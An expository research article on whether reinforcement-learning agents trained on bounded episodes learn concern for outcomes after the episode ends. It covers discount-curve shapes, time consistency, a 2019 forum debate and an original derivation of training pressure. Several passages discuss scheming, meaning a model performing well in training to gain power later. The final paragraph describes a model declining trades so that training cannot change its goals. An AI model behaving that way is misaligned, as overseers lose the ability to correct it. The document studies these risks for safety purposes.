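# Hard episode cutoffs and smoothly decaying concern in learned goals

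## Episodes, training pressure and concern for later outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers usually divide this training into episodes, stretches of activity with a beginning and an end, and the score for an action counts only what happens before its episode ends. It is unclear whether the system also learns to care only about what happens within the episode. If it did, it would have little reason to plan for the distant future, so the question interests people who worry about AI systems seeking power. They have debated it mostly in forum posts and one long report, and published experiments provide only indirect evidence.

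Suppose an agent is trained to collect gold coins in a simulated yard. After ten minutes a bell rings, the developers count the coins, and the yard resets. The agent could learn to value only coins collected before the bell, to value coins more the sooner it gets them, or to value coins equally whenever they are collected. In an ordinary episode, an agent with any of these goals would gather as many coins as possible, so the developers cannot tell from its behavior which goal it has. The goals lead to different behavior once the agent can trade coins now for coins later, for instance by spending its last minute on a machine that will keep collecting after the bell. This example is a version of one in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which points out that an agent trained on a ten-minute window could still learn to maximize coins over all time.

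### How reward changes the agent

The agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) fix how likely it is to take each action in each situation. That mapping from situations to actions is the agent's policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the basic update to the parameters θ as

Δθ ∝ Ψ_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

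Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and Ψ_t measures how well things went. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ_t is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The episode boundary comes in through Ψ_t. An action cannot change earlier rewards, so a common choice, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 3*, is to add up the rewards from the action onward: G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, where T is the last step of the episode. Many algorithms then subtract a baseline, an estimate of the total to expect from that situation, so that Ψ_t measures whether the actual total was higher or lower.

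In an invented example, the agent at minute nine can either build its machine, which leaves time for 3 coins before the bell and yields 20 after it, or keep gathering, which yields 5 before the bell and none after. With a baseline of 4, building scores −1 and gathering scores +1, so the agent becomes less likely to build. The scores would be the same if building yielded 20 million coins after the bell, because only coins collected before the bell count.

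Now suppose the agent gets 4 coins before the bell whether or not it builds. Both actions score zero, so neither becomes more or less likely. Training of this kind discourages the agent from giving up in-episode reward for the sake of later outcomes, but it doesn't discourage concern for later outcomes as such. The forum post *IID vs Myopia* observes that when episodes are separate, strategies that reach across them bring no benefit, so a learner has no need to acquire them. That seems right, but the lack of benefit doesn't give the learner a reason to avoid such strategies.

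A reward can depend on a forecast of what will happen after the episode ends. For example, a skilled supervisor might look at a machine the agent has half built, predict how many coins it will later gather, and reward the agent accordingly. That reward arrives within the episode and counts toward its total. Carlsmith sets such cases aside and counts only outcomes that affect the update by actually happening. But he warns that developers could use forecasts to train agents with long-term aims on short episodes, as a company might by rewarding decisions that look good for its profits ten years out.

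Another worry is that training might reinforce giving up reward in one episode to gain more in the next. Suppose an agent can pay one coin today to start tomorrow's episode with ten. Agents with this habit will tend to have good days, but Carlsmith, after consulting reinforcement learning specialists, concluded that at least some algorithms do not reinforce it. Their updates favour the better action within today's episode and give no credit to the policy that brought about a rich start. He remained unsure about agents that cannot tell a rich start from a poor one, since a rich start would then bring more reward than the agent expected, and this might strengthen the policy that led to it.

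For the plain update above, this worry does not apply on average, because the ten inherited coins add the same amount to the total whichever action the agent takes today. They act like a baseline, and Lambert notes that a term that does not depend on the action contributes zero to the expected update. Other algorithms lack this guarantee. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that some learned to cooperate across episodes even though their designers had set them to ignore future reward.

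### Two meanings of "episode"

Results like that one led Carlsmith to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the span of time that training punishes the model for ignoring. If a training run began on 1 January 2023 and finished on 1 July, its incentivized episode was at most six months long, because no update could have responded to anything that happened later. It may have been much shorter. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the engineers call an episode, usually because they give reward at the end of it, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot.

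The period that engineers call an episode is often the same as the period whose outcomes influence the training updates. If the yard resets after ten minutes and nothing carries over, for example, both periods last ten minutes. But the two can differ. Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and someone might call each prediction an episode. Carlsmith thinks training would still reward looking further ahead, because the usual network design also gives the model an incentive to compute things at one token that will help it predict later ones.

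Carlsmith uses "episode" on its own to mean the incentivized episode. It ends at the episode boundary, after which nothing that happens can affect the training signal for an action. He admits that this definition has a drawback, which is that people can't determine an episode's length from the engineers' labels. They have to examine the algorithm, and probably run experiments too.

### Goals that stop at the boundary

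A *within-episode goal*, such as getting coins before the bell, leaves the agent indifferent in practice to what its actions cause after the episode ends. A *beyond-episode goal*, such as getting coins at any time, gives it some concern for those outcomes.

A within-episode goal need not mention time. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares only whether its answer to a user is honest. Honesty is a property of the answer itself, so once the model has answered, it has nothing left to care about. A model that wants someone to solve the mathematics problem in front of it also has a goal that doesn't mention time, but if the episode ends with the problem unsolved, the model still wants someone to solve it.

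If a model's goal does involve a deadline, the model may measure it in different units from its developers. The episode boundary falls at a moment of calendar time, but a model in training might learn a limit of a hundred keystrokes or a certain number of simulation steps. It is unclear how many days or weeks that limit would amount to once the model is working in the outside world. Carlsmith takes this as a modest reason to expect goals that extend past the episode boundary.

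Beyond-episode goals matter for safety mainly because of *scheming*. A model schemes if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for the sake of a goal that extends past the episode. Carlsmith lists three requirements:

- The model understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards.
- It has a beyond-episode goal.
- It believes that earning reward now will serve that goal, by bringing more power to itself or to other AI systems.

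A beyond-episode goal is necessary for scheming but far from sufficient. The coin-whenever agent might not know that it is in training, or might see no way to turn a good score into later influence. In 2023, Carlsmith's personal estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

High scores alone do not reveal a schemer, because a model that simply wants reward on the current episode also scores well. OpenAI's alignment blog similarly distinguishes a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means, for example to avoid modification or to gain influence later. The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives rough probabilities for near-future systems that pursue reward. It assigns 55% to models that want only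 the reward that reinforces their current action and 45% to models that want reward beyond the episode. The 45% consists of 25% for models that protect this goal by suppressing it during training and 20% for models that do not. These are guesses too, but they show that people who have thought about the problem consider both outcomes plausible.

### Discounting, uncertainty and values

An agent's "time horizon" can mean a setting in the training code, a belief about the future, or a preference, and these are easy to confuse.

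The discount factor γ is a setting from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies reward for each further step of delay. A coin k steps away adds γ^k to the total. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, a coin at the bell counts for about 0.25% as much as a coin at the start. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introductory course on the field, justifies discounting by the intuition that cash now is better than cash later and by mathematical convenience, since an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it.

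Developers also choose γ for reasons unrelated to patience. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied algorithms that run with a lower discount factor than the task specifies. They proved that for a standard method of estimating future reward, lowering γ has the same effect as penalizing large estimates (after some rescaling). In their experiments, lowering γ helped most when data were scarce. According to Lambert, developers of language models usually set γ to 1 because they want to improve the whole answer. We therefore can't safely infer an agent's values from γ. In the update described earlier, the sum stops at the end of the episode whatever γ is.

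An agent that is unsure whether an episode will continue can act as if it discounts future reward. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) draw on a 1998 paper by Sozou to interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With a constant risk λ of being cut off, an agent's chance of lasting t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). So an agent that values all coins equally but expects a 1% chance at every step that the game will end makes the same choices as one that is certain the game will continue and discounts by 0.99.

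If both agents learn that the game is certain to continue, the uncertain agent starts investing in distant coins, while the impatient one behaves as before. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who discount the future only to the extent that it is uncertain or beyond their control, not because they care less about it. The same distinction applies at the episode boundary. An agent that ignores the time after the episode only because it believes its environment will cease to exist has a beyond-episode goal, and could begin to act on it if it learns otherwise.

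That leaves the preference. A weight function w(t) describes it by giving how much the agent cares about an outcome at time t, leaving aside how likely the outcome is. For the coin agent, with invented weights that halve every five minutes for "the sooner the better", it looks like this:

| Learned goal | Coin at minute 2 | Coin at minute 9 | Coin at minute 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins before the bell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
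| Coins, the sooner the better | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Coins, whenever | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The before-the-bell goal has a hard cutoff at minute ten, where its weight falls from 1 to 0. The weight of the sooner-the-better goal decays smoothly, with no jump at minute ten. The part of w(t) after the boundary is its tail. No reward ever came from minute 11, so training put no direct pressure on the last column, and its entries depend on how the network generalizes from the other columns.

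This raises the questions of whether training will produce goals with a tail or goals whose weight reaches exactly zero at the boundary, and whether a small tail would matter. An agent that gives a coin at minute 11 a thousandth of the weight it gives a coin at minute nine will nearly always act as though it had no tail, but it would give up one coin at minute nine for more than a thousand at minute 11.

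## The possible shapes of concern over time

The coin agent's goal could cut off at the bell, decay gradually or have no time limit. Learned goals could also take other shapes, and theorists who study idealized agents have worked out how several of them behave. Their results help clarify what "smooth" means, because a goal can fade without any jump and still give no weight to what happens after the episode boundary.

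### Formulas and graphs

In the formulas below, t is the time of an outcome and T is the episode boundary, both counted from the start of the episode. Some formulas also include the present moment, n, because the agent measures delay from that point.

| Shape | Weight on an outcome at time t |
|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 1 if t < T, otherwise 0 |
| Rolling horizon | 1 if t − n < H, otherwise 0 |
| Exponential decay | γ^(t − n), with γ between 0 and 1 |
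| Hyperbolic decay | 1/(1 + k(t − n)) |
| Ramp | 1 until time a, then 1 − (t − a)/δ, then 0 from a + δ on |
| Constant floor | 1 if t < T, otherwise a small number ε |
| No time limit | 1 at all times |

In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter define the cutoff (which they call a fixed lifetime), the rolling horizon, both kinds of decay and the case without a limit. They don't define the ramp or the floor, but both are necessary for arguments about learned goals.

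The graph of a fixed cutoff is a flat line at 1 that drops straight to 0 at the boundary. A rolling horizon has the same shape, but its edge stays H steps ahead of the agent. If H is ten minutes, an agent that has just entered the yard cares about exactly the ten minutes of the episode. By minute nine, it cares about everything up to minute 19. This agent would build the coin machine just before the bell and lose reward by doing so, and that loss puts some pressure on it to change.

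Exponential decay removes the same fraction of the weight at every step, so its curve is steep at first, then shallow, and never reaches zero. Hyperbolic decay flattens out much sooner. With γ = 1/2 and k = 1, both curves lose half their height in the first step, but after ten steps the exponential is down to 1/1024 and the hyperbola only to 1/11. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compares the effect of one more step of delay. On the hyperbola, the first step halves the weight, but the step from nine to ten leaves 10/11 of it.

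A ramp stays level, then slopes down to zero over a width δ and remains there. A constant floor drops like a cutoff, but from 1 to ε instead of to zero, and stays at ε forever. With no time limit, the graph is a flat line.

### Time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Write w_n(t) for the weight that the agent gives to time t when the present moment is n. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each n, there is a positive number α_n such that

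w_n(t) = α_n · w_1(t) for all t ≥ n

In words, its weights over the remaining time must be a scaled copy of the weights it started with. The scaling doesn't change its choices, because multiplying every option's value by the same number leaves the options in the same order.

A fixed cutoff meets the condition because the agent uses the same weights throughout. So does any other curve fixed to calendar dates, including a ramp or a floor. Exponential decay meets it even though the agent measures delay from the present, because γ^(t − n) is γ^t multiplied by γ^(−n), a factor that is the same for every date t. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other curve measured from the present keeps the agent's plans consistent (a flat line counts as the case γ = 1).

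A rolling horizon makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. With H = 2, an agent gives step 3 no weight at step 1 but full weight at step 2, and no rescaling can turn a weight of 0 into 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a fixed lifetime for its agents to avoid this problem.

Lattimore and Hutter show how bad the trouble can get. In their example an agent can collect one reward, once, and the reward grows while it waits. It is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, 4/5 at step 4, and so on. Take an agent with H = 2, which counts only the current step and the next one:

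- At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step. It waits, planning to collect at step 2.
- At step 2 the 3/4 has come into view. It can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again.
- The same comparison comes up at every later step, and the agent ends with nothing.

An agent with a fixed cutoff after step 10 would wait until then and collect 10/11. One that decays exponentially with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at step 3, because by then the next increase is too small to make up for a 10% loss of weight. It would already have planned this at steps 1 and 2. The agent with no time limit is perfectly consistent but never collects, because waiting another step always gives a slightly larger reward. It has no best plan in this environment, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorems exclude such cases by assumption.

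Hyperbolic decay also makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time if the agent restarts the curve at each moment. With k = 0.2 per day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since it values the $110 at about $92 (110/1.2). If both payments are 30 days further off, it prefers the $110, which it values at about $15.30, to the $100, which it values at about $14.30. It will reverse that preference when the $100 comes due.

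In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that repeatedly departed from its own plan. Agents could take a reward of 4 at any step or spend six steps on a task with a reward of 1,000. At each of 200 steps, one agent with hyperbolic discounting planned to take the small reward now and begin the long task at the next step, but it never began. Agents with exponential discounting kept to their plans at every discount factor tested.

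An agent that understands its own inconsistency can do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat its present and future selves as players in a game. In the H = 2 example, one stable arrangement is for the agent to collect only at even-numbered steps. At step 2, it knows it would pass at step 3, and anything later is beyond its horizon, so it takes the 2/3. The agent might also try to change its own time preferences, which would affect how long a learned cutoff lasts.

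Small errors in the weights do limited harm if every reward lies between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, by the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive times, plus an arbitrarily small term. A goal that training had fixed to the calendar only approximately would therefore not lead to endless postponement. The bound offers no such assurance where one later outcome could be a million times larger than the rest.

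Time consistency doesn't determine whether a learned goal includes concern for what happens after the episode ends. Concern that stops completely at a fixed cutoff is time-consistent, and so is concern that continues indefinitely at a constant minimum level.

### Someone has to choose a time scale

Most of these formulas contain a number that fixes how far ahead the agent looks. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) looked for a way to avoid choosing it. A fixed lifetime works if the designers know how long the agent will run, but they rarely do, partly because they will run it for longer if it performs well. Exponential decay sets no deadline, but Hutter writes that "every damping introduces a time scale," which in this case is 1/(1 − γ) steps.

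Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls the apparent absence of a horizon an illusion. He measures the horizon as the number of steps that hold half of the agent's remaining weight, about 14 for γ = 0.95. Some tasks will need a longer horizon than any fixed number, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

Dropping the limit altogether avoids the choice but can lead the agent to put off reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days of holiday by working s days in a row, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday. Only holidays bring reward. If the agent will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live forever, working longer always earns a longer holiday, so it never stops working and gets no reward.

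A middle course is to let the weight fall as a power of the date, such as 1/t². Someone still has to choose the power, but the horizon then grows with the agent's age. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies within roughly the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, within roughly the next 1,000. Hutter remarks that people seem to plan about as many years ahead as they have already lived. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, add that such an agent is consistent over time without committing to any horizon in advance.

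When a goal is learned, nobody chooses its cutoff date or decay rate, so training has to set it. The need for a rate weakens one argument for expecting decay, which is that a gradual curve must be easier to learn because it has no deadline. Only a goal with no time limit needs neither a date nor a rate.

### Not knowing when the episode will end

An agent can also behave as though its concern decayed when its values contain a hard cutoff. Suppose that it values only coins collected before the bell, but the bell may ring at any moment. In any particular episode, a coin at time t has weight 1 if the bell has not yet rung and weight 0 if it has. The agent doesn't know which will be true, so it averages:

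expected weight at t = 1 × P(still running at t) + 0 × P(already over) = P(still running at t)

The uncertain agent therefore plans with a curve that gives the chance of the episode lasting that long.

If the bell has a 10% chance of ringing after each step, a coin now counts in full, a coin at the next step counts 0.9, one ten steps away 0.35 and one fifty steps away 0.005. Offered 3 coins now or 5 later, the agent will wait four steps (5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3) but not five (5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.95). An agent that discounts coins by 10% per step makes the same choices, because of the equivalence between risk and discounting described earlier.

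In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) trace that equivalence to a 1970 book and stress that it holds only in expectation. A risk-averse agent may treat a 35% chance of a coin differently from a guaranteed coin that it values at 0.35.

Fedus and colleagues used the same kind of equivalence in a small experiment. Their agent chose among paths, where longer ones led to larger rewards. They trained it with hyperbolic discounting in a world without danger, then compared its estimates with the undiscounted value of each path in a world where it might die on the way. The estimates were close to correct because the hyperbolic discounting matched the pattern of risk.

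So observing that an agent discounts gradually is poor evidence that its goal extends past the episode boundary. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to change what the agent believes about the end of the episode. Two offers would do this, provided the agent believes them.

For one offer, the experimenter announces that the bell will not ring before step 20, and lets the agent choose between 3 coins now and 5 at step 10. The agent that was only uncertain about when the bell would ring now gives the 5 coins full weight and waits, while the agent whose values decay still counts them as 1.7 and takes the 3.

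In the other test, the experimenter announces that the bell will ring at step 5, and offers 1 coin now or a guaranteed 100 at step 10. The uncertain agent takes the single coin because it gives no weight to anything after the bell. The agent with decaying values treats the 100 coins as worth 35 now, so it waits.

Making both offers helps distinguish an agent with no time limit from one that cares about nothing after the bell. The agent with no time limit, which discounts only because it thinks the yard may vanish, would wait both times. If it were offered only the five coins, it would look like the other agent.

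If the agent doesn't know how likely the bell is to ring, its curve changes shape. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant risk can produce hyperbolic decay, and that the expected risk falls the longer the agent survives. With one set of starting beliefs, for example, the agent expects a risk of about 10% per step at first, 5% after 10 steps and 1% after 90, so it becomes more patient as the episode goes on. An agent that values things hyperbolically and restarts the curve at each moment would be as impatient at step 90 as at the start.

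The two agents also differ in whether they keep their plans as time passes. At time n, the surviving agent divides its original curve by the chance of having lasted until n, which only rescales the curve. It therefore keeps its plans, by Lattimore and Hutter's condition, while the agent that restarts its hyperbola does not. An agent needs some record of the time elapsed to keep its plans. Schultheis and colleagues and Moghimi and colleagues both criticize the method of Fedus and colleagues on this point, because it uses one unchanging rule. Moghimi and colleagues got higher returns, in a simple environment and in Atari games, when they let the rule depend on time.

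A poor clock can have a similar effect at a fixed boundary. Suppose the bell always rings at minute 10, but the agent thinks minutes 9, 10 and 11 are equally likely. It will give a coin at minute 10.5 a third of full weight, and a coin after minute 11 none. The partial weight comes from a mistaken belief about when the bell rings, and a better clock would remove it, but an observer might take it for a short tail of concern.

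### What "smooth" can mean

Calling a learned goal smooth can imply that it has no jump at the boundary, that its tail never reaches zero, or that its tail is heavy enough to change what the agent does. The table shows that a goal can have some of these properties without the others. In the table, concern is evaluated from just before the boundary, and the ramp starts at T.

| Shape | Jump at T? | Weight long after T | Total weight after T |
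|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Yes | Zero | Zero |
| Rolling horizon | No | Zero | Limited |
| Ramp | No | Zero | Limited |
| Exponential decay | No | Positive | Limited |
| Hyperbolic decay | No | Positive | Unlimited |
| Constant floor | Yes | Positive | Unlimited |
| No time limit | No | Positive | Unlimited |

If a weight function has no jump and is still positive at the boundary, some concern must extend past it, but possibly not for long. A ramp that starts at the bell and reaches zero five seconds later gives no weight to anything after that. A ramp that reaches zero exactly at the bell has no tail, though an agent with this goal would neglect the last few coins and lose reward in training. For an agent that acts in steps, the distinction between a ramp and a cutoff can disappear, since a ramp narrower than one step gives the same weights as a cutoff.

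With a constant floor, concern drops almost as sharply as with a hard cutoff but never reaches zero. Evidence that networks can learn sharp drops would therefore not be enough to show that learned concern stops at the episode boundary. The network would also have to bring the weight down to zero, or close enough to make no difference.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, defines an effective horizon as a span long enough to hold all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight on future rewards. With exponential decay, this span stays the same as the agent ages. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that it also stays within a fixed limit for any weights that fall faster than an exponential. An agent can safely ignore rewards beyond this horizon only if they are not much larger than nearby rewards.

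## The argument that learned concern leaks past the boundary

An agent gets no reward for caring about what happens after an episode ends, so an argument that its concern will leak past that boundary has to rest on something other than reward. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made such an argument in 2019 in the comments on a forum post by Wei Dai. Dai gave a reason to think that training would remove the leak.

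### The 2019 exchange

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described a system that answers questions and learns from a random sample of them. For the sampled questions, nobody reads the system's answer. A program compares it with an independently produced correct answer and adjusts the system. Each question is a separate episode. Dai still saw a danger that training might produce a system that cared about more than its error on the current question.

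A commenter called Ofer described a learning algorithm that leaves the system alone after a success and scrambles all its parameters after a failure. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it will settle on a system that keeps succeeding, perhaps because that system uses each episode to make the next one easier. Dai answered that gradient descent works differently, because the gradient from a single episode points away from parameters that lower performance in that episode and raise it in later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the worry might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, added that most commonly used algorithms roughly converge to the best reward within each episode. Krueger and colleagues found exceptions the following year.

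Hubinger thought concern for later episodes could arise in two ways. Developers might use a training method that rewards it, such as population-based training, which copies the systems that have performed best over many episodes. Or an ordinary method might produce it anyway, because agents that care about the long run are simpler or easier for training to find.

Dai doubted the second possibility. An agent probably has parameters that control how farsighted it is, such as a discount rate or a planning horizon. If concern for later episodes lowers its reward in the current one, then making it slightly less farsighted will raise that reward. Gradient descent should keep making that change until the agent cares only about the current episode.

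Hubinger disagreed. His argument has four premises, of which he left the second unstated:

1. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor applies to steps within an episode. There is no discount factor for the time between episodes, because the algorithm stops counting at the boundary.
2. The agent learns a preference that resembles this discount factor.
3. The boundary is messy, meaning that actions in one episode can affect later ones, as they would for an agent working in the real world.
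4. The most natural way for such an agent to generalize is to keep applying its discount factor past the boundary, which is only an artefact of training.

The first premise is true of the standard algorithms, and the third is true of some training setups, though not of a yard that resets completely. The second is more doubtful. Developers of language models usually set the discount factor to 1 and, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes, usually give a single reward at the end of the episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return, so the model never encounters a gradual decline that it could continue. If it continued the flat pattern it did encounter, it would care about later outcomes as much as earlier ones.

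Even where the discount factor is below 1, the leak that Hubinger describes would be substantial from the start. The agent discounts by delay from the present, so with a factor of 0.99 per second, an agent one second from the end of the episode gives a coin two seconds after the end about 97% of the weight of a coin now. The fourth premise depends partly on whether a continued curve is easier for networks to learn than a sudden drop, as spectral bias (their tendency to fit slowly varying patterns first) might suggest.

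Dai replied that he had been thinking of his question-answering system, whose episodes don't need to have any steps to discount. He repeated that a preference for reward in later episodes would not survive training, and asked why developers couldn't also set the per-step factor to zero. Developers could do this for a system that gives one answer, but an agent that ignored everything after its next step would gather coins poorly. Neither of them pursued this further. Hubinger never said why training would fail to reduce an adjustable weight, and Dai said he was confused about the setting Hubinger had in mind.

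Researchers still argue that training would remove any weight a model gives to other episodes. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organization, argues that a reward-seeking model with any such weight would be willing to give up some reward in the current episode for reward in others, and that training would correct this.

### How hard training pushes

This reasoning gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength. The following derivation and its extensions later in the section are original to this reference and are not published results.

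Suppose that the coin agent chooses x, the share of its effort to spend on the machine that will gather coins after the bell. Let f(x) be its in-episode reward, g(x) the later outcome and e its post-episode weight. The agent chooses x to maximize

f(x) + e·g(x)

but training rewards only f(x). Let x* be the choice that maximizes f. The slope f′ is zero there, as at the top of a hill, and the second derivative f″, which measures how sharply the hill curves, is negative. The post-episode weight moves the agent's choice some distance d away from x*. To a first approximation, the agent stops where

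f″·d + e·g′ = 0, so d = e·g′/|f″|

Near the top of a hill, height falls with the square of the distance, so the agent's in-episode loss is about

½·|f″|·d² = e²·g′²/(2|f″|)

The pressure on e is the rate at which this loss grows with e, which is e·g′²/|f″|. The pressure is proportional to e and the loss to e², so dividing e by ten divides the pressure by ten and the lost reward by a hundred.

For example, let f = 1 − x² and g = x. The first bit of effort on the machine barely lowers f, perhaps because the agent uses idle moments, and each further bit lowers it more. The agent then chooses x = e/2, which lowers f by e²/4.

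| Post-episode weight e | Effort on the machine | In-episode loss | Pressure on e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 |

Dai is right that the pressure on e is downward. This holds at every positive weight, so nothing in this model would make e settle above zero. How fast e shrinks depends on how the network stores it. If e is itself a parameter and the step size is 0.01, each update removes half a percent of it. It then falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 920 updates and to 0.0001 after another 920, though it never reaches exactly zero.

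If the network instead stores the logarithm of e, as programmers often do to keep a number positive, a small e responds less to any change in the parameter, and the same fall from 1 to 0.01 takes about a million updates. It is unclear which of these is closer to what a real network does, if either is.

A weak push in the other direction would also keep e above zero. If a preference for simpler goals pushed e upward with constant strength b, the two pressures would balance at e = b·|f″|/g′². In the example, a push of 0.001 would hold e at 0.002.

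Developers would have trouble seeing a leftover weight in the agent's scores. A weight of 0.01 lowers the average score by 0.000025. If scores vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.1, developers would need about 16 million episodes to get the standard error of the average down to that size.

All of this assumes that the agent has a separate adjustable number for its concern about later outcomes. Carlsmith is sceptical of a similar picture, in which a model has a "goal slot" whose contents training can swap without changing the rest of its thinking. He doubts that people are built that way. If concern for the future is spread across many habits and beliefs, training could stop the agent from building the machine without changing most of that concern, for example by teaching it that machines in this yard tend to break.

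### Trades that training never offers

Many choices are all-or-nothing, and then the pressure can disappear entirely. Suppose that option A pays 1 coin now and nothing later, while option B pays 0.9 now and 5 later. The agent prefers B if

0.9 + 5e > 1, that is, if e > 0.02

An agent with a weight of 0.019 chooses A, as would an agent with no concern for later outcomes. It loses no reward, so this choice puts no pressure on e. The same thing happens with continuous choices if even the first bit of effort on the machine appreciably reduces reward, because a small enough weight won't justify that loss.

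Real agents often choose at random, with probabilities that favour the option they value more, so the threshold is not sharp. At e = 0.01 the agent values B at 0.95 and A at 1, so it may sometimes choose B, and training will discourage that choice when it happens. More tempting offers also lower the threshold. If training includes a chance to give up 0.001 coins for 1,000 later, only weights below one in a million avoid correction.

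If the episodes never offer such a trade, training puts no pressure on the agent's concern for later outcomes, whatever its weight. In the formula, g′ is then zero because nothing the agent does affects the later outcome. Goals that produce the same behavior throughout training can still produce different behavior afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

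Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general result that fits this picture. They treat a model's possible outputs as a population, and give each output a score s for how much of some trait it shows. A training update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when the update favours outputs that show more of the trait, and negative when it favours outputs that show less. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose the agent works on its machine in half of its episodes, and an update multiplies the probability of those episodes by 0.9 and the probability of the rest by 1.1. The share of episodes in which it works on the machine then falls from 50% to 45%. If the agent never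 works on the machine, s is zero for every output, so the covariance is zero too.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany reward and rarer if they tended to accompany failure, closely matching the equation. They also note that a trait absent from every action can't become more or less common.

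That conclusion covers traits that show up in the network's outputs. A weight that never affects an output could still change as a side effect of other training, and the full Price equation has a second term for such changes. So an agent that never faces a tradeoff between episodes might keep its concern for later outcomes, lose it, or gain more, without any effect on its reward.

Researchers may eventually be able to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, partly so that people can test arguments that have so far been qualitative.

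### Goals without a time limit

Hubinger's argument starts with a learned discount factor. Carlsmith's main reason for expecting beyond-episode goals is the simpler point that goals don't have time limits by default. If a model wants a mathematics problem solved, giving it only five minutes limits how long it can work, but doesn't obviously limit what it wants. Developers would have to do extra work to make it indifferent to what happens after the five minutes, and they may not know how.

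This predicts a different shape, because a goal that never had a deadline doesn't fade at all. Its e therefore starts at 1, where training pushes hardest in the derivation, provided that the episodes offer any trades. So the argument is strongest for agents that can do little during training to affect what happens afterwards.

Carlsmith also considers a model whose goals stay indefinite for much of training. It may have a mix of habits and half-formed preferences in favour of collecting coins, which is enough to score well. Later, perhaps, it reflects on them and concludes that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after similar reflection on ethics. Carlsmith doesn't think the comparison is strong evidence, since many people never reflect so systematically and those who do often still choose short-term goals. But if something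 similar happened to an AI system, training might have no definite post-episode weight to reduce until late in the process.

However, training penalizes a model for sacrificing reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem sometime in the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved, but it would earn a bad score. A model can also lose reward in less dramatic ways, by spending effort on outcomes that don't count toward its score.

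Developers can also deliberately offer the coin agent many chances to give up coins now for more coins after the bell, and train it against accepting. In the derivation, this increases g′, and doubling the later stakes quadruples the loss. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism about models that don't yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand might refuse the trade because it expects training to change its goals if it accepts. Its loss would then be zero whatever its post-episode weight, and the derivation would no longer apply.

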